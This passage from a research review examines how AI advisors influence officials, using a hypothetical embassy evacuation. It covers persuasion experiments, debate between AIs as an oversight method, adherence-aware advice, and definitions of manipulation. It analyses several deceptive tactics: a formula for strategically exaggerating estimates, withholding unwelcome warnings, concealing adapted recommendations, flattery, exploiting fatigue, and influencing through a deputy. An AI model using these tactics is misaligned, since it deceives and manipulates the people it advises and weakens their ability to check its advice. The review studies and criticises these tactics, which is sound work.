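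Tailoring can also mean answering the reasons a person gives, as in the conspiracy experiments. This seems more useful because it addresses the disagreement itself. If the ambassador doubts the forecast because the garrison has held out before, an advisor should explain what has changed. The experiments don't show whether this kind of tailoring helps true claims more than false ones, since the models that promoted conspiracy theories could answer objections too.

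Appeals to feelings and values did no better than the alternatives tested. In the 2025 experiments, simply telling a model to be persuasive worked better than moral reframing, which links an argument to the listener's values, or deep canvassing, which relies on listening and sharing personal experiences. In the 2026 experiments, human persuaders who said they relied on stories, values or listening did no better than those who relied on facts. In *Dialogues on Democracy* (2026), AI conversations reduced false beliefs about the 2020 US election among 1,802 Republicans, and tailoring the arguments to people's values worked about as well as tailoring the information.

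None of these experiments compared how well emotional appeals work for right and wrong advice. A vivid description of a captured embassy would be equally frightening whether the chance of capture was 5% or 70%, so there is little reason to expect fear to make right advice more persuasive than wrong advice. The same goes for flattery, which predicted persuasion in Jones and colleagues' experiments. A friendly manner can also make people less wary. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes research in which people trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even when it was badly wrong.

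Claude became less persuasive over the course of the quiz experiment. On the first question, it got people to give its answer about 13 percentage points more often than human persuaders did, but this lead shrank by about a point with each question. The decline came mostly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer, where its success rate fell by about 1.6 points per question, or 14 points over the whole quiz. Its success rate when arguing for right answers didn't clearly change. People who had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer despite Claude's arguments also accepted its answers less often afterwards.

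Jones and colleagues found no such learning when participants received no feedback. The results may differ because Liu and colleagues paid people for accuracy and warned them that their partner's input might not be helpful. A ministry could easily give its officials the same warning. However, participants answered a new question each time in the quiz, so the decline in Claude's influence is no evidence that repeating an argument to a minister who has already rejected it would help.

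### Explanations and thinking first

Explanations often make people agree with AI advice more without helping them find its mistakes, even though they give people something to check. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four ways of giving AI advice: an overall recommendation alone, with a separate recommendation for each type of input, with a written explanation, or with both. Appropriate reliance was 61.8% with the overall recommendation alone and 66.9% with both additions.

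Nearly all of the improvement came from following the AI more often. For every 10 points by which people became more likely to follow right advice, they became about 9 points more likely to follow wrong advice. The published figures imply that the AI was right about three quarters of the time, so the formula gives

0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 9 ≈ 5 points,

which is close to the improvement the researchers found. With an AI that was right only 40% of the time, the same explanations would have made decisions slightly worse.

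This result is less surprising given that a language model can write a fluent case for either option, including the wrong one, and readers without independent knowledge have no easy way to spot the flaw. Explanations are most likely to help when they point to something the reader can verify. For example, "the rebels cut the road on Tuesday" is more useful to a minister than "the rebels have the momentum", because the minister can ask for a satellite image to check it.

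Showing people more than one answer may work better, perhaps because it reminds them that they have a choice to make. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports results for 122 low-confidence questions. The AI had answered only 46 of them correctly. When people saw the AI's top two answers, their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on the questions it had got right. On the questions it had got wrong, they did no worse than people without help, although they still adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

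Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice, for example by asking the minister to write down a probability and the two strongest reasons for it. This should make automatic agreement harder. It could also help the minister recognise a bad argument, since true arguments had a clear advantage in Jones and colleagues' experiments only among people who were confident in their own answer. But it might also make the minister cling to a wrong first estimate and reject correct advice. A prompt that reduced acceptance of correct and incorrect advice equally would help only if the system were usually wrong.

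*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) attributes over-reliance on AI partly to incentives that don't reward independent thinking. Dynamic incentives reduced over-reliance and improved the joint performance of people and AI, but fixed incentives led people to pursue the reward at the expense of good decisions. A ministry that judged officials by how often they overruled the system might likewise get more disagreement but no better decisions.

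### Debate between two AI advisors

A single advisor usually presents one case, but in a debate two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. Researchers first proposed this as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, but it could also help officials make decisions. For example, one system might argue that the capital will fall within a month and the other that it will hold.

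Debate between AIs is meant to make a false argument easier to expose by having a capable opponent look for its weaknesses. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using pairs of statements, one true and one false, about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the statements in three short turns. Some participants picked a statement before and after reading the debate. Others questioned a single AI consultant, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others.

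| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, with several people's answers combined by weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Every debate included both sides, so the improvement means that people moved towards the truth more often than away from it, and debate therefore passes the test. The single consultant didn't pass because the effects of its right and wrong arguments roughly cancelled out.

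The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Going by the percentages, only about 90 people judged debates and about 80 questioned the consultant, so the gap between the two groups' final scores could easily be due to chance. The debate group also started lower, which left more room for improvement. And 57.6% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

People who were more confident after a debate were more often right, though. In a larger pool of debate judgements, people were right 61% of the time, but those who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time. A minister who still feels unsure after hearing both sides may have good reason to ask for more evidence. Further discussion among the judges added nothing, while voting worked well, so a ministry might do better to collect officials' separate judgements after a debate than to make them reach a consensus.

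*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a better result. Human judges reached 70.1% accuracy after debates about controversial factual claims. The benefit of debate seems to depend on whether the debaters know more than the judge. In studies reviewed by Carro and colleagues, debate worked best when the debaters could read a source that the judge couldn't see. Without such an advantage, it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Another study found that debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling which answer is right.

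A crisis may meet these conditions when two AI systems have read thousands of reports that the minister has no time to read. But if both systems rely on the same false report, neither has a reason to challenge it. Debate also takes time, and it can settle a forecast more easily than a recommendation, because a recommendation also depends on the minister's values.

A ministry can't assume that debate would help an AI judge in the same way. In one of Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but most other models showed no significant improvement, and one small model became much less accurate.

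### How the methods compare

| Method | Main evidence | Does it favour right advice? |
|---|---|---|
| More evidence, accurate or not | True and false cases moved beliefs about equally | No |
| Evidence under an accuracy rule | 11 points towards the truth, 5 towards falsehood | Yes |
| Explaining the recommendation | 10 points more acceptance of right advice, 9 of wrong advice | Barely |
| Showing two possible answers | Gain where the AI was right, no clear loss where it was wrong | Probably |
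| Thinking first | May reduce acceptance of both | Unclear |
| Personal tailoring | Added 0.43 points to persuasion | Unknown |
| Emotional appeal | No more persuasive than evidence | Unknown, but unlikely |
| Repeated persuasion on new questions | Only wrong arguments clearly lost force | Yes, with alert users |
| Debate | Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% | Yes, under some conditions |

These results come from different tasks, so the effect sizes aren't comparable. But the more successful methods all either restrict what the advisor can claim or give the listener an alternative to consider. Methods that only make one case more impressive do much worse.

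### Experts and officials

Most people in these experiments were online participants who had agreed to discuss a subject chosen for research, so we don't know how ministers or ambassadors would respond to the same arguments.

Knowledge of an issue might protect officials somewhat from AI persuasion. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. This difference is modest, and it doesn't show how knowledge changed the AI's total effect. In the conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues found that people who used AI often were harder to persuade, while people who trusted AI were easier. Education made only a small difference.

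The national security professionals in Logg and colleagues' experiment gave little weight to any advice, which would protect them from wrong arguments but also stop them benefiting from right ones. So whether experts' resistance is good depends on whether expertise reduces the effect of wrong arguments (h) more than the effect of right ones (g). Researchers could test this by having an AI system argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others, with officials who know the region and officials who don't. They would need to tell participants afterwards which arguments were false.

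People may be more likely to side with the truth when they have to answer for a decision in public. Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after the conversation, and say how likely they were to share it. Arguments against the theory cut the share of people willing to post in support of it by 24 percentage points. Arguments for the theory raised that share by at most 9 points with any model, even though most of the models had changed private beliefs about equally in both directions. People seem to be more careful about a claim when others will see them make it. A minister who must defend the evacuation in parliament might examine an AI system's case with similar care, but could also choose whichever option is easier to defend.

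## Choosing what to recommend when advice is only partly followed

A minister who accepts an AI system's arguments may still carry out only part of what it recommends, so the best recommendation can depend on what the minister will do with it. The system's forecasts shouldn't change, because the chance that a city will fall doesn't depend on whether the minister believes the forecast.

### Why good advice can do worse than none

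Most algorithms choose recommendations as if people will always follow them. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) drop that assumption in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*. They cite a field experiment in which merchants overrode 71% of a decision tool's recommendations, which cut profitability by about 6%. They also cite a World Health Organization finding that patients' long-term adherence to treatment for chronic illness can be as low as 50%.

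Their model gives the decision-maker a usual policy, meaning what that person would do without advice in each situation that could arise. The algorithm recommends a different policy. The adherence level, θ, is the probability that the decision-maker does what the advisor recommends. What happens in practice is a mixture:

actual policy = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × usual policy

With θ = 0.7, the decision-maker follows the advice 70% of the time and falls back on habit 30% of the time. Distrust, private information and forgetfulness all have the same effect in the model as reasons for not following the advice.

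When each decision stands alone, the result of partly followed advice falls between the results of the two policies. If searching the ship that the system recommends is worth 10 more than the official's usual choice, an official who listens half the time gains 5 on average. The best advice is then the same at every adherence level above zero.

Partly following a recommended policy can be worse than ignoring it when one decision determines which choices come next. The policy can lead people into a situation they would never have reached by themselves, where their usual choices work badly. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give the example of a doctor who starts a new treatment they aren't used to prescribing. In one of their calculations, the recommended policy is better than the usual one if the person always follows it, but worse if they follow it less than 95% of the time. They prove that for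 any adherence level strictly between 0 and 1, the harm can be arbitrarily large, depending on the problem.

### An evacuation that may stop halfway

Suppose embassy staff can shelter in the building, which we value at 40 points. They could instead drive to a port and then board a ship. A completed evacuation is worth 100, but if the minister calls it off after the drive, the staff are stranded at the port, which is worth −60. If the chance of completing the plan once the staff reach the port is q, the plan is worth

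100q − 60(1 − q) = 160q − 60.

This is more than 40 only if q is above 62.5%.

Now suppose that the minister has always sheltered staff in the past, and would call off an evacuation if left to habit. At each stage, the minister follows the system's advice with probability θ. A recommendation to evacuate is then worth

40(1 − θ) + θ(160θ − 60) = 40 + θ(160θ − 100).

| Adherence level at each stage | Value of recommending evacuation | Value of recommending shelter |
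|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 40 |
| 80% | 62 | 40 |
| 62.5% | 40 | 40 |
| 50% | 30 | 40 |
| 30% | 24 | 40 |
| 0% | 40 | 40 |

At 50%, the minister shelters the staff half the time, completes the evacuation a quarter of the time and strands them a quarter of the time. The average is 30, worse than the 40 the minister would have got without advice. The harm is greatest at about 31%. Below that, the minister starts the evacuation too rarely to do as much harm.

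The best recommendation switches from shelter to evacuation at θ = 62.5%, so the system needs a precise estimate of θ only near that point. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the best advice always changes in steps like this. They also prove that advice chosen for the correct adherence level never does worse on average than the person's usual policy, since the advisor can always recommend that policy.

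The minister may be more likely to follow the advice at one stage than at the other. If the chance of starting is a and the chance of finishing once started is q, recommending evacuation is worth 40 + a(160q − 100), so only q determines whether it is the better recommendation. It averages about 53 points with a minister who starts 30% of the time and then finishes 90% of the time, but only about 8 with one who starts 90% of the time and then finishes 40% of the time. An advisor that judged ministers by how readily they agreed would recommend evacuation to the second minister instead of the first.

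How much is lost by ignoring partial adherence depends on how bad the operator's usual policy is. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet simulated a machine that wears out, with an operator whose usual policy was never to repair it. Advice that ignored partial adherence achieved up to 13% less than the best adapted advice, although no adaptation was needed once adherence reached 88%. When the usual policy was to repair the machine after it broke, the largest loss was 4%.

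These results assume that the algorithm models the problem correctly, so that following it more often never makes the outcome worse. In practice, people are sometimes right to override it. When the merchants overrode their tool, profits rose on products whose sales were growing, where they probably had more information than the tool had. Low adherence may therefore indicate poor advice. Adherence is also hard to estimate for a minister who might order one evacuation in a career, although crisis exercises could show how often officials abandon plans halfway.

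### Giving advice only where it helps

An advisor can also adapt by giving less advice. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, point out that advice can improve an expert's decision only when it contradicts the expert's first judgement. Resolving contradictions takes time and effort, which can lead experts to stop using a system. The researchers therefore judge an advisor by how much it improves the person's decisions after subtracting this time and effort, rather than by its own accuracy.

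Suppose an official disagrees with a system about whether various ceasefires will hold, and switches to the system's answer in 40% of these cases. If the system is right in 70% of the disagreements, its advice raises the official's accuracy on them by

0.4 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 16 percentage points.

If the system is right in only 45% of those disagreements, accuracy falls by 4 points. A system could be right about most ceasefires and still do harm if it is usually wrong when it disagrees with the official. A system that is less accurate overall could be the better advisor if it advises only on the kinds of cases the official often gets wrong, and judges those cases well. In tests that combined real data with simulated human behaviour, advisors designed this way added more value than conventional ones.

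Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, apply the same idea to a series of decisions. At each step, their machine can recommend an action or leave the choice to the person, and every recommendation carries a fixed penalty. They prove that the best policy advises only where advice can improve the expected result by at least that penalty. Raising the penalty gradually shows which moments matter most, because advice at those moments is the last to disappear.

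Under this rule, the machine gives no advice to people who are already doing nearly as well as possible, or to people who are doing badly but are unlikely to listen. That is sensible for a video game or a driving aid, but risky for a government. Suppose a forecast is worth 20 points if the minister acts on it, and reading it takes attention worth 4 points. If the minister accepts 60% of welcome forecasts and 10% of unwelcome ones, a welcome forecast is worth 12 points on average and an unwelcome one only 2, which is less than the attention it takes. The system would therefore pass on the good news and withhold the bad, much as a sycophantic advisor would.

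Larger stakes reduce this problem, since a warning worth 1,000 points would be worth giving even with a 10% chance of acceptance. But the system would still be deciding what to tell the minister based on the minister's prejudices. A ministry could prevent this by listing the kinds of warning that the system must always deliver.

### What happens when an AI sometimes gives no advice

Abstention means withholding advice on some decisions under a policy the advisor has told the user about. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested how abstention affects people's response to the advice they do receive. In their preregistered experiment, 455 people made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or a retirement plan, each with two good options and several poor ones. Participants chose an option, saw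 the AI's response and could then change their answer. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

One group received advice on every decision. The other was told the AI would give advice when its input was likely to help, and saw the message "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. On the last two decisions, everyone received a recommendation for a good option they hadn't chosen.

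| Share who accepted the final recommendations | AI always gave advice | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their own financial skill highly (top 30%) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The fall in the second row could easily be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups' responses was statistically significant. How expert people thought they were predicted how they responded to abstention, but their actual accuracy before receiving advice did not.

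Abstention seems to have preserved the self-rated experts' willingness to listen rather than increased it. Among those whose first answer was wrong, the two groups accepted advice at similar rates before any abstention (57% and 61%). Afterwards, acceptance fell to 41% among those who always received advice and rose slightly to 67% among those who sometimes didn't. The advice was good throughout, so bad recommendations can't explain the decline.

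Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to mental effort. Self-rated experts found the task about 20% less demanding when the AI sometimes abstained. By the researchers' own estimate, lower effort accounts for only 2.3 of the roughly 15 percentage points by which acceptance rose, which leaves most of the increase unexplained. They also measured effort after the decisions, so accepting the advice may have led people to remember the task as easier.

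For an ambassador who discounts every forecast, fewer and better-chosen recommendations might work better than a constant stream. The same approach might deprive a minister new to the region of help they wanted. The experiment can't show whether abstention helps people tell good advice from bad, because every recommendation in it was good. Abstention might have made the self-rated experts more willing to accept bad advice as well as good.

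The AI also abstained at random, although participants believed it was choosing when its input would help. A deployed system would need an actual rule for when to abstain and would have to explain it. Otherwise, officials might take missing advice to mean that nothing is wrong, which is a form of automation bias. If a system can't forecast sieges well, its morning report to the minister should include that limitation rather than omit the siege.

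### Exaggerating to offset a discount

An advisor that expects an official to move only part of the way towards its estimate could overstate the estimate. Inflated confidence is one version of this, but the same trick works with any number. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, work out how far an advisor should overshoot to bring a person's final estimate to a chosen target. If the person gives advice a weight of w, the advisor should report

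first estimate + (target − first estimate) / w.

Suppose an official thinks that 1,000 citizens need evacuating, the system estimates 2,000, and the official gives its advice a weight of 0.5. An honest report would move the official's estimate to 1,500. To move it to 2,000, the system would have to report 3,000.

A second complication, from Liu and Sinchaisri, is that the official might also ask a personal AI assistant. Suppose this assistant estimates 1,500, and the official gives equal weight to all three numbers. If the official is certain to consult the assistant, the system should report 3,500 to reach its target. If there is only a 50% chance of this, no single report can reach the target in both cases, and the best one is about 3,150. The official then ends up slightly too high without the assistant, at about 2,080, and too low with it, at about 1,880.

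This all assumes that the official takes each report at face value. Once the official notices that the system's figures are usually too high, the advantage disappears.

| Situation | System reports | Weight on advice | Official's final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report | 2,000 | 0.5 | 1,500 |
| Exaggeration that the official doesn't notice | 3,000 | 0.5 | 2,000 |
| Official notices and halves the weight | 3,000 | 0.25 | 1,500 |
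| System exaggerates more, and official discounts further | 5,000 | 0.1 | 1,400 |
| System returns to honest reports | 2,000 | 0.1 | 1,100 |

In the third row, the exaggeration has achieved nothing. In the fourth, the official ends up further from the system's estimate than an honest report would have left them. The last row is the most damaging, because the official almost ignores an honest figure and can't tell that the exaggeration has stopped. An official who worked out the exact rule could reverse it and get back to 1,500, although Li and colleagues' participants didn't correct for an AI's overconfidence that precisely.

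Exaggeration can also do harm while it still works. In the second row, the official has fully adopted the system's estimate and given up their own information. If the true number is 1,200, the honest report would have left the official 300 too high, while the exaggerated one leaves them 800 too high. If the system and the official are equally accurate and make independent errors, the best estimate was 1,500, which the honest report would have produced. An advisor could also use the formula to move the official to any other estimate, including one that serves the advisor's interests and not the official's.

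Liu and Sinchaisri tried a simpler form of exaggeration in an online game that 69 people played as part of a university course. Players acted as city managers and forecast figures such as the number of grant applications. In some rounds, if a personal AI's number was too low, the city's AI gave one that was too high by the same amount, and vice versa. Players didn't know about this policy. Their average error was 24.9 with the exaggerated advice and 30.3 with ordinary advice, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from 15.4 points better to 4.5 points worse.

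This is weak evidence for exaggeration, even though the conditions were ideal. The researchers used the true answer to construct the exaggerated advice, which a real advisor can't do. Players would have had a perfect forecast if they had averaged the two AIs' numbers, but they also relied on their own first estimates and didn't weight the two AIs equally.

The same study shows how hard it is to know how much to exaggerate. When the city's AI was the only source of advice, one standard method estimated the weight players gave its advice at 0.65, and another estimated it at 0.38. In the evacuation example, the AI would need to report about 2,540 if the weight were 0.65 and about 3,630 if it were 0.38.

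### Letting people adjust the output

Some remedies for under-reliance don't change what the algorithm recommends. The best known lets people adjust the algorithm's output. In the 2018 paper *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to forecast high school students' scores on a maths test. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. If they chose the model, some had to use its forecasts unchanged, while others could adjust them within limits.

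Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with forecasts of hourly bicycle rentals.

| Task | Chose the model when they couldn't change it | Chose the model when they could adjust it |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores, laboratory | 32% | 73–76% |
| Test scores, online | 47% | 68–71% |
| Bicycle rentals, online | 51% | 74% |

In the online test-score experiment, it hardly mattered whether people could adjust each forecast by 10, 5 or only 2 percentiles. On average, they used about half of the adjustment they were allowed. In all three experiments, people who could adjust the model's forecasts made more accurate forecasts than people who couldn't, mainly because more of them used the model.

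Showing people how the model worked had much less effect. Bohlen and colleagues gave some participants charts of how temperature, time of day and other factors affected its forecasts. Of these, 64% chose the model, compared with 60% of those who saw no charts. This difference could easily be due to chance. Participants saw the charts only once, before they knew they would have to choose, so a better explanation might have more effect.

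Giving people control may not reliably reduce aversion. Cheng and Chouldechova's 2023 study, also called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, only partly confirmed the effect and reported trouble reproducing earlier results. Letting people choose the algorithm used to train a model reduced aversion, but letting them change the model's inputs did not. Giving them control over both the training and the output worked no better than either alone.

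A minister already has more control than any of these participants, because a minister can accept only part of the advice. The experiments are more relevant to plans that an office adopts as a whole, such as an automated alert level or a set evacuation procedure. For an evacuation, a ministry could let the ambassador change the route and the hour of departure but keep the essential steps fixed. The ambassador's changes might make the plan slightly worse, but that is better than the embassy abandoning an ideal plan partway through.

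Other remedies have an average effect that is small by the usual convention. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 32 experiments on reducing algorithm aversion and found an overall effect size of 0.23. Changing the context in which people use the algorithm worked best, with an effect size of 0.55. They recommend further research on telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, and on describing the task in more objective terms.

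People who become less averse to algorithms don't necessarily judge better. Telling them that an algorithm is popular would probably make them accept right and wrong advice alike, because popularity is weak evidence that its forecast of a particular siege is right. Describing an evacuation as an objective problem could mislead a minister about how much the choice depends on values. Letting people adjust the output at least gives them a chance to correct a mistake. In the bicycle experiment, 68 of the 280 participants forecast more accurately than the model, and 67 of those 68 had seen its predictions.

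### Labelling a second-best plan

Adapting a recommendation to what people will do can be entirely honest. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe an example from Alibaba's warehouses, where an algorithm told workers which box to use for each order. It didn't account for items that fold or compress, so workers often overruled it. Researchers changed the recommendations that workers seemed most likely to overrule. Workers then departed from the recommendations 19% less often and packed 4.5% faster.

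In the embassy case, an honest system would tell the minister that a completed evacuation is the best outcome and that sheltering the staff is second best. It would also say that the minister should start an evacuation only if the chance of finishing it is above 62.5%, and should otherwise shelter the staff. It could add that it recommends shelter because ministers have abandoned half of such operations in past exercises.

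A system that concealed the adaptation would tell the minister only that sheltering was best. This would wrongly deceive the minister, and it would prevent anyone from correcting the system's estimate of how likely the minister is to complete an evacuation. If the system assumes a 50% chance but this minister would finish 90% of the time, evacuation is worth 84 points, yet the minister shelters for 40. The recommendation could also mislead other officials. A desk officer might conclude that the road to the port is impassable, when the system recommended sheltering only because the minister might not finish the evacuation.

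The same distinction applies to selective advice. A system adapts openly if it tells officials which questions it won't answer, but not if it silently omits warnings it expects a minister to reject. Strategic exaggeration doesn't work if the system discloses it.

Telling a minister that they might lose their nerve could offend them, but the system can put the condition in the plan instead. For example, it could recommend that the staff leave only once the ship is in port and the minister has signed the order for them to board. Signing early makes it harder to stop halfway. If that raises the chance of completion above 62.5%, the system can honestly recommend the evacuation.

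## Where persuasion becomes manipulation

An AI advisor that says only true things can still influence a minister in ways that seem wrong, for example by saving its arguments until the minister is exhausted. Rational persuasion means changing someone's mind with evidence and reasons they can assess, while coercion leaves them no acceptable alternative. Manipulation is usually thought to be different from both, but philosophers don't agree on what it is. Robert Noggle and Shlomo Cohen each published a book on the subject in 2025. In *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, De Marco and Davies announced a debate between the two for September 2026, with replies from four other philosophers in March 2027.

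### Eight ways to influence a minister

The embassy example gives us a way to compare the rival definitions. An AI system puts the chance that the capital will fall within a month at 70%, after allowing for a relief column that is on its way. It has recommended evacuation, and the minister is unconvinced. The system could now do any of the following:

1. Repeat the same warning every hour, with no new information.
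2. Describe, accurately, how rebels captured the staff of another embassy that evacuated too late.
3. Say that staying means a 70% chance of losing the embassy, without adding that there is a 30% chance of keeping it.
4. Say that the chance is 86%.
5. List the evidence that the city will fall and leave out the relief column.
6. Wait until two in the morning, when the minister is tired, and then ask for a decision.
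7. Tell the minister that only a leader of rare judgement would see the need to leave now.
8. Make its case to the minister's trusted deputy, who then argues for evacuation without mentioning the system.

The minister can still refuse in all eight cases, so none of them is coercion.

### Bypassing reason

Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), sorts most definitions of manipulation into three groups, which treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

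If manipulation had to bypass reason completely, very little would count as manipulation. Subliminal advertising, as popularly imagined, would count, because a hidden message makes someone want a drink without giving them anything to think about. But Noggle lists ten everyday tactics, including guilt trips, nagging and exaggeration, and none of them stops the target from deliberating. A minister who hears flattery or a false probability still thinks about whether to evacuate.

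A looser definition, which counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, includes too much. Graphic pictures of the effects of smoking may give smokers no new information, yet they don't seem manipulative. Nor does dressing up for a job interview, although the clothes are little evidence of what someone is like at work. In the embassy case, the story of the captured staff might affect the minister mainly through fear, but that fear could be appropriate if the minister had been treating the danger as an abstraction. An advisor that had to avoid all emotion would have to describe even a likely massacre in neutral terms.

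Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, adds the objection that an AI system might be so trustworthy that people follow its advice without deliberating. That would bypass their reasoning, but it might also be sensible, as it is for an official who can't tell a good system's errors from its successes.

Massimo Renzo's more careful version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that manipulators use people's reasoning rather than bypass it. They intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons. Noggle replies that this depends on which reasons matter. The minister may have a moral reason to protect the staff, a strategic reason to support an ally and a selfish reason to avoid a scandal, and the same influence could help the minister respond to one while obscuring another.

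### Trickery

Deception is the most familiar form of manipulation, and trickery accounts extend the idea from false beliefs to other faulty states of mind. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compared beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting:

- Beliefs should be true, and people should pay attention to the ones that are relevant.
- Desires should match what the person believes there is most reason to do.
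- Emotions should fit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it.

On this account, manipulating someone means trying to move one of these levers away from what the influencer thinks is its ideal setting. In *Othello*, Iago manipulates Othello by making him jealous over an affair that Iago knows never happened. But someone who vividly describes starving children so that a listener will give their suffering its proper weight is moving the listener towards the ideal, which Noggle calls non-rational counselling. The same method can therefore be manipulation in one case and not in another.

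On this definition, the system may tell the story of the captured embassy if it judges that the minister is underrating the danger. It must not leave out the relief column, because that would keep a relevant fact from the minister. Noggle treats charity scams the same way when they omit how much of each donation goes on salaries and other overheads.

Inflated confidence is a harder case. Suppose the system says 86% because it expects the minister to discount the figure and end up believing 70%. The minister's belief about the siege would then move towards what the system thinks is true. But this still seems to be manipulation, because the minister would also believe that the system's own estimate was 86%, which the system knows is false.

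Nagging and peer pressure are the best counterexamples to accounts that define manipulation as trickery. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone doesn't have to create any false belief. Because Noggle's account focuses on the influencer's intentions, he also accepts the odd conclusion that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fears doesn't manipulate anyone, although stirring up those fears may be worse than manipulation.

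Intentions are an even bigger problem when an AI system does the influencing. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that people generally think AI systems lack intentions and argues that manipulation nobody intended could be a greater threat than deliberate misuse. Looking at the developer's intentions instead may not help, because a model might learn to flatter ministers without anyone at the company wanting it to.

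### Pressure

Other definitions treat manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an example from Faden, Beauchamp and King, who wrote a history of informed consent. A doctor makes clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced the drug is the best choice, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor.

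Hourly warnings could work the same way if the minister agrees only to make them stop. The deputy could also exert pressure, because rejecting a trusted colleague's advice is awkward. The number of warnings matters, since a single reminder barely burdens the minister. Repeating a warning can also be useful if the minister missed it the first time.

Manipulation doesn't always involve pressure. Iago deceives Othello without making him worse off for refusing. Most philosophers who discuss pressure therefore claim only that some manipulation works by pressure. Joel Rudinow defines manipulation as using deception or playing on a supposed weakness. His definition covers both kinds, and it also fits the system that waits until the minister is tired.

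That definition doesn't explain what deception and pressure have in common. More recently, Noggle argues that both lead people into mistakes. Deception gives them a faulty belief or emotion, while pressure makes them act against their better judgement. A tired minister who signs the order while still thinking the staff should stay has made the second kind of mistake.

It isn't clear that pressure always works like this. If an adviser keeps asking a busy minister to change the font in a briefing, the minister may be sensible to give in, but the adviser has still nagged the minister into it. Cohen doubts that any definition can cover every case. He thinks there is no sharp boundary, and that influences can be more or less manipulative depending on features such as secrecy and the use of psychological weaknesses.

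### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This explains why it seems wrong to conceal the relief column or choose a moment when the minister is tired. The minister can't resist an influence without knowing about it.

The best counterexamples are again nagging and guilt trips, which people usually notice. A defender could reply that someone who recognises the pressure and gives in has still made their own decision, even if for a bad reason. But this would make disclosure a complete defence. A system that announced it would send a warning every ten minutes until the minister gave up would not count as manipulative.

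Secrecy matters a great deal in the case of the deputy. Suppose the minister starts out thinking that the city is equally likely to fall or hold, and then accepts the system's 70%. The deputy, who has been persuaded by the system, also says 70%. If the minister thinks that the deputy reached this figure independently, the odds that the city will fall are

(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 5.4, or a probability of about 84%.

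The minister has counted the same evidence twice. Nobody has said anything false, but the result is almost the same as if the system had claimed 86%. The deputy could avoid this by saying, "I've read the system's report and find it convincing." The minister should then stay near 70%, or go slightly higher if the deputy has checked the evidence.

Influencing someone through other people raises a separate question, even without secrecy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Rudinow's example of a man who fakes a suicide attempt to get into a psychiatric ward. He fools a police officer but not the psychiatrist, who has to admit him under hospital rules because the officer requests it. The man influences the officer by deceiving him and the psychiatrist by changing her situation. Noggle preferred to call the second kind of influence "maneuvering". An AI system would be doing something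 similar if it got the deputy to schedule the decision for a day when the main opponent of evacuation was away.

### Indifference to reasons

In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk argues that manipulation is sometimes hidden but always careless. On this view, manipulators want to influence someone but don't care whether their method shows that person a reason to do what they want. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he later called this indifference, because "careless" suggested that manipulators are lazy when many plan thoroughly. One of his examples is people who share fake news to show that they belong to a group. They may not be trying to make anyone believe a falsehood, but they don't choose the stories to inform their readers.

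This definition suits AI systems because it doesn't require an intention to mislead. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, software picked whichever of a model's possible replies seemed most persuasive, without checking whether it gave people a good reason to change their minds. On Klenk's view, we could call the result manipulative without deciding whether the model had beliefs or goals.

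A difficulty is that an indifferent influencer can still give good reasons. A salesperson might read out accurate safety figures only because doing so helps sell cars. The customers learn exactly what they need to know, so it seems strange to call this manipulation. Similarly, a system trained only to persuade might give the minister only accurate evidence because such evidence is persuasive.

Klenk could reply that the customers were lucky, since the salesperson would switch to false figures if those sold more cars. The experiments support this concern, because the models made more inaccurate claims when researchers pushed them to be more persuasive. But it may be clearer to call such a salesperson dangerous than to call every accurate sales pitch manipulative.

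### Choices people would endorse when better informed

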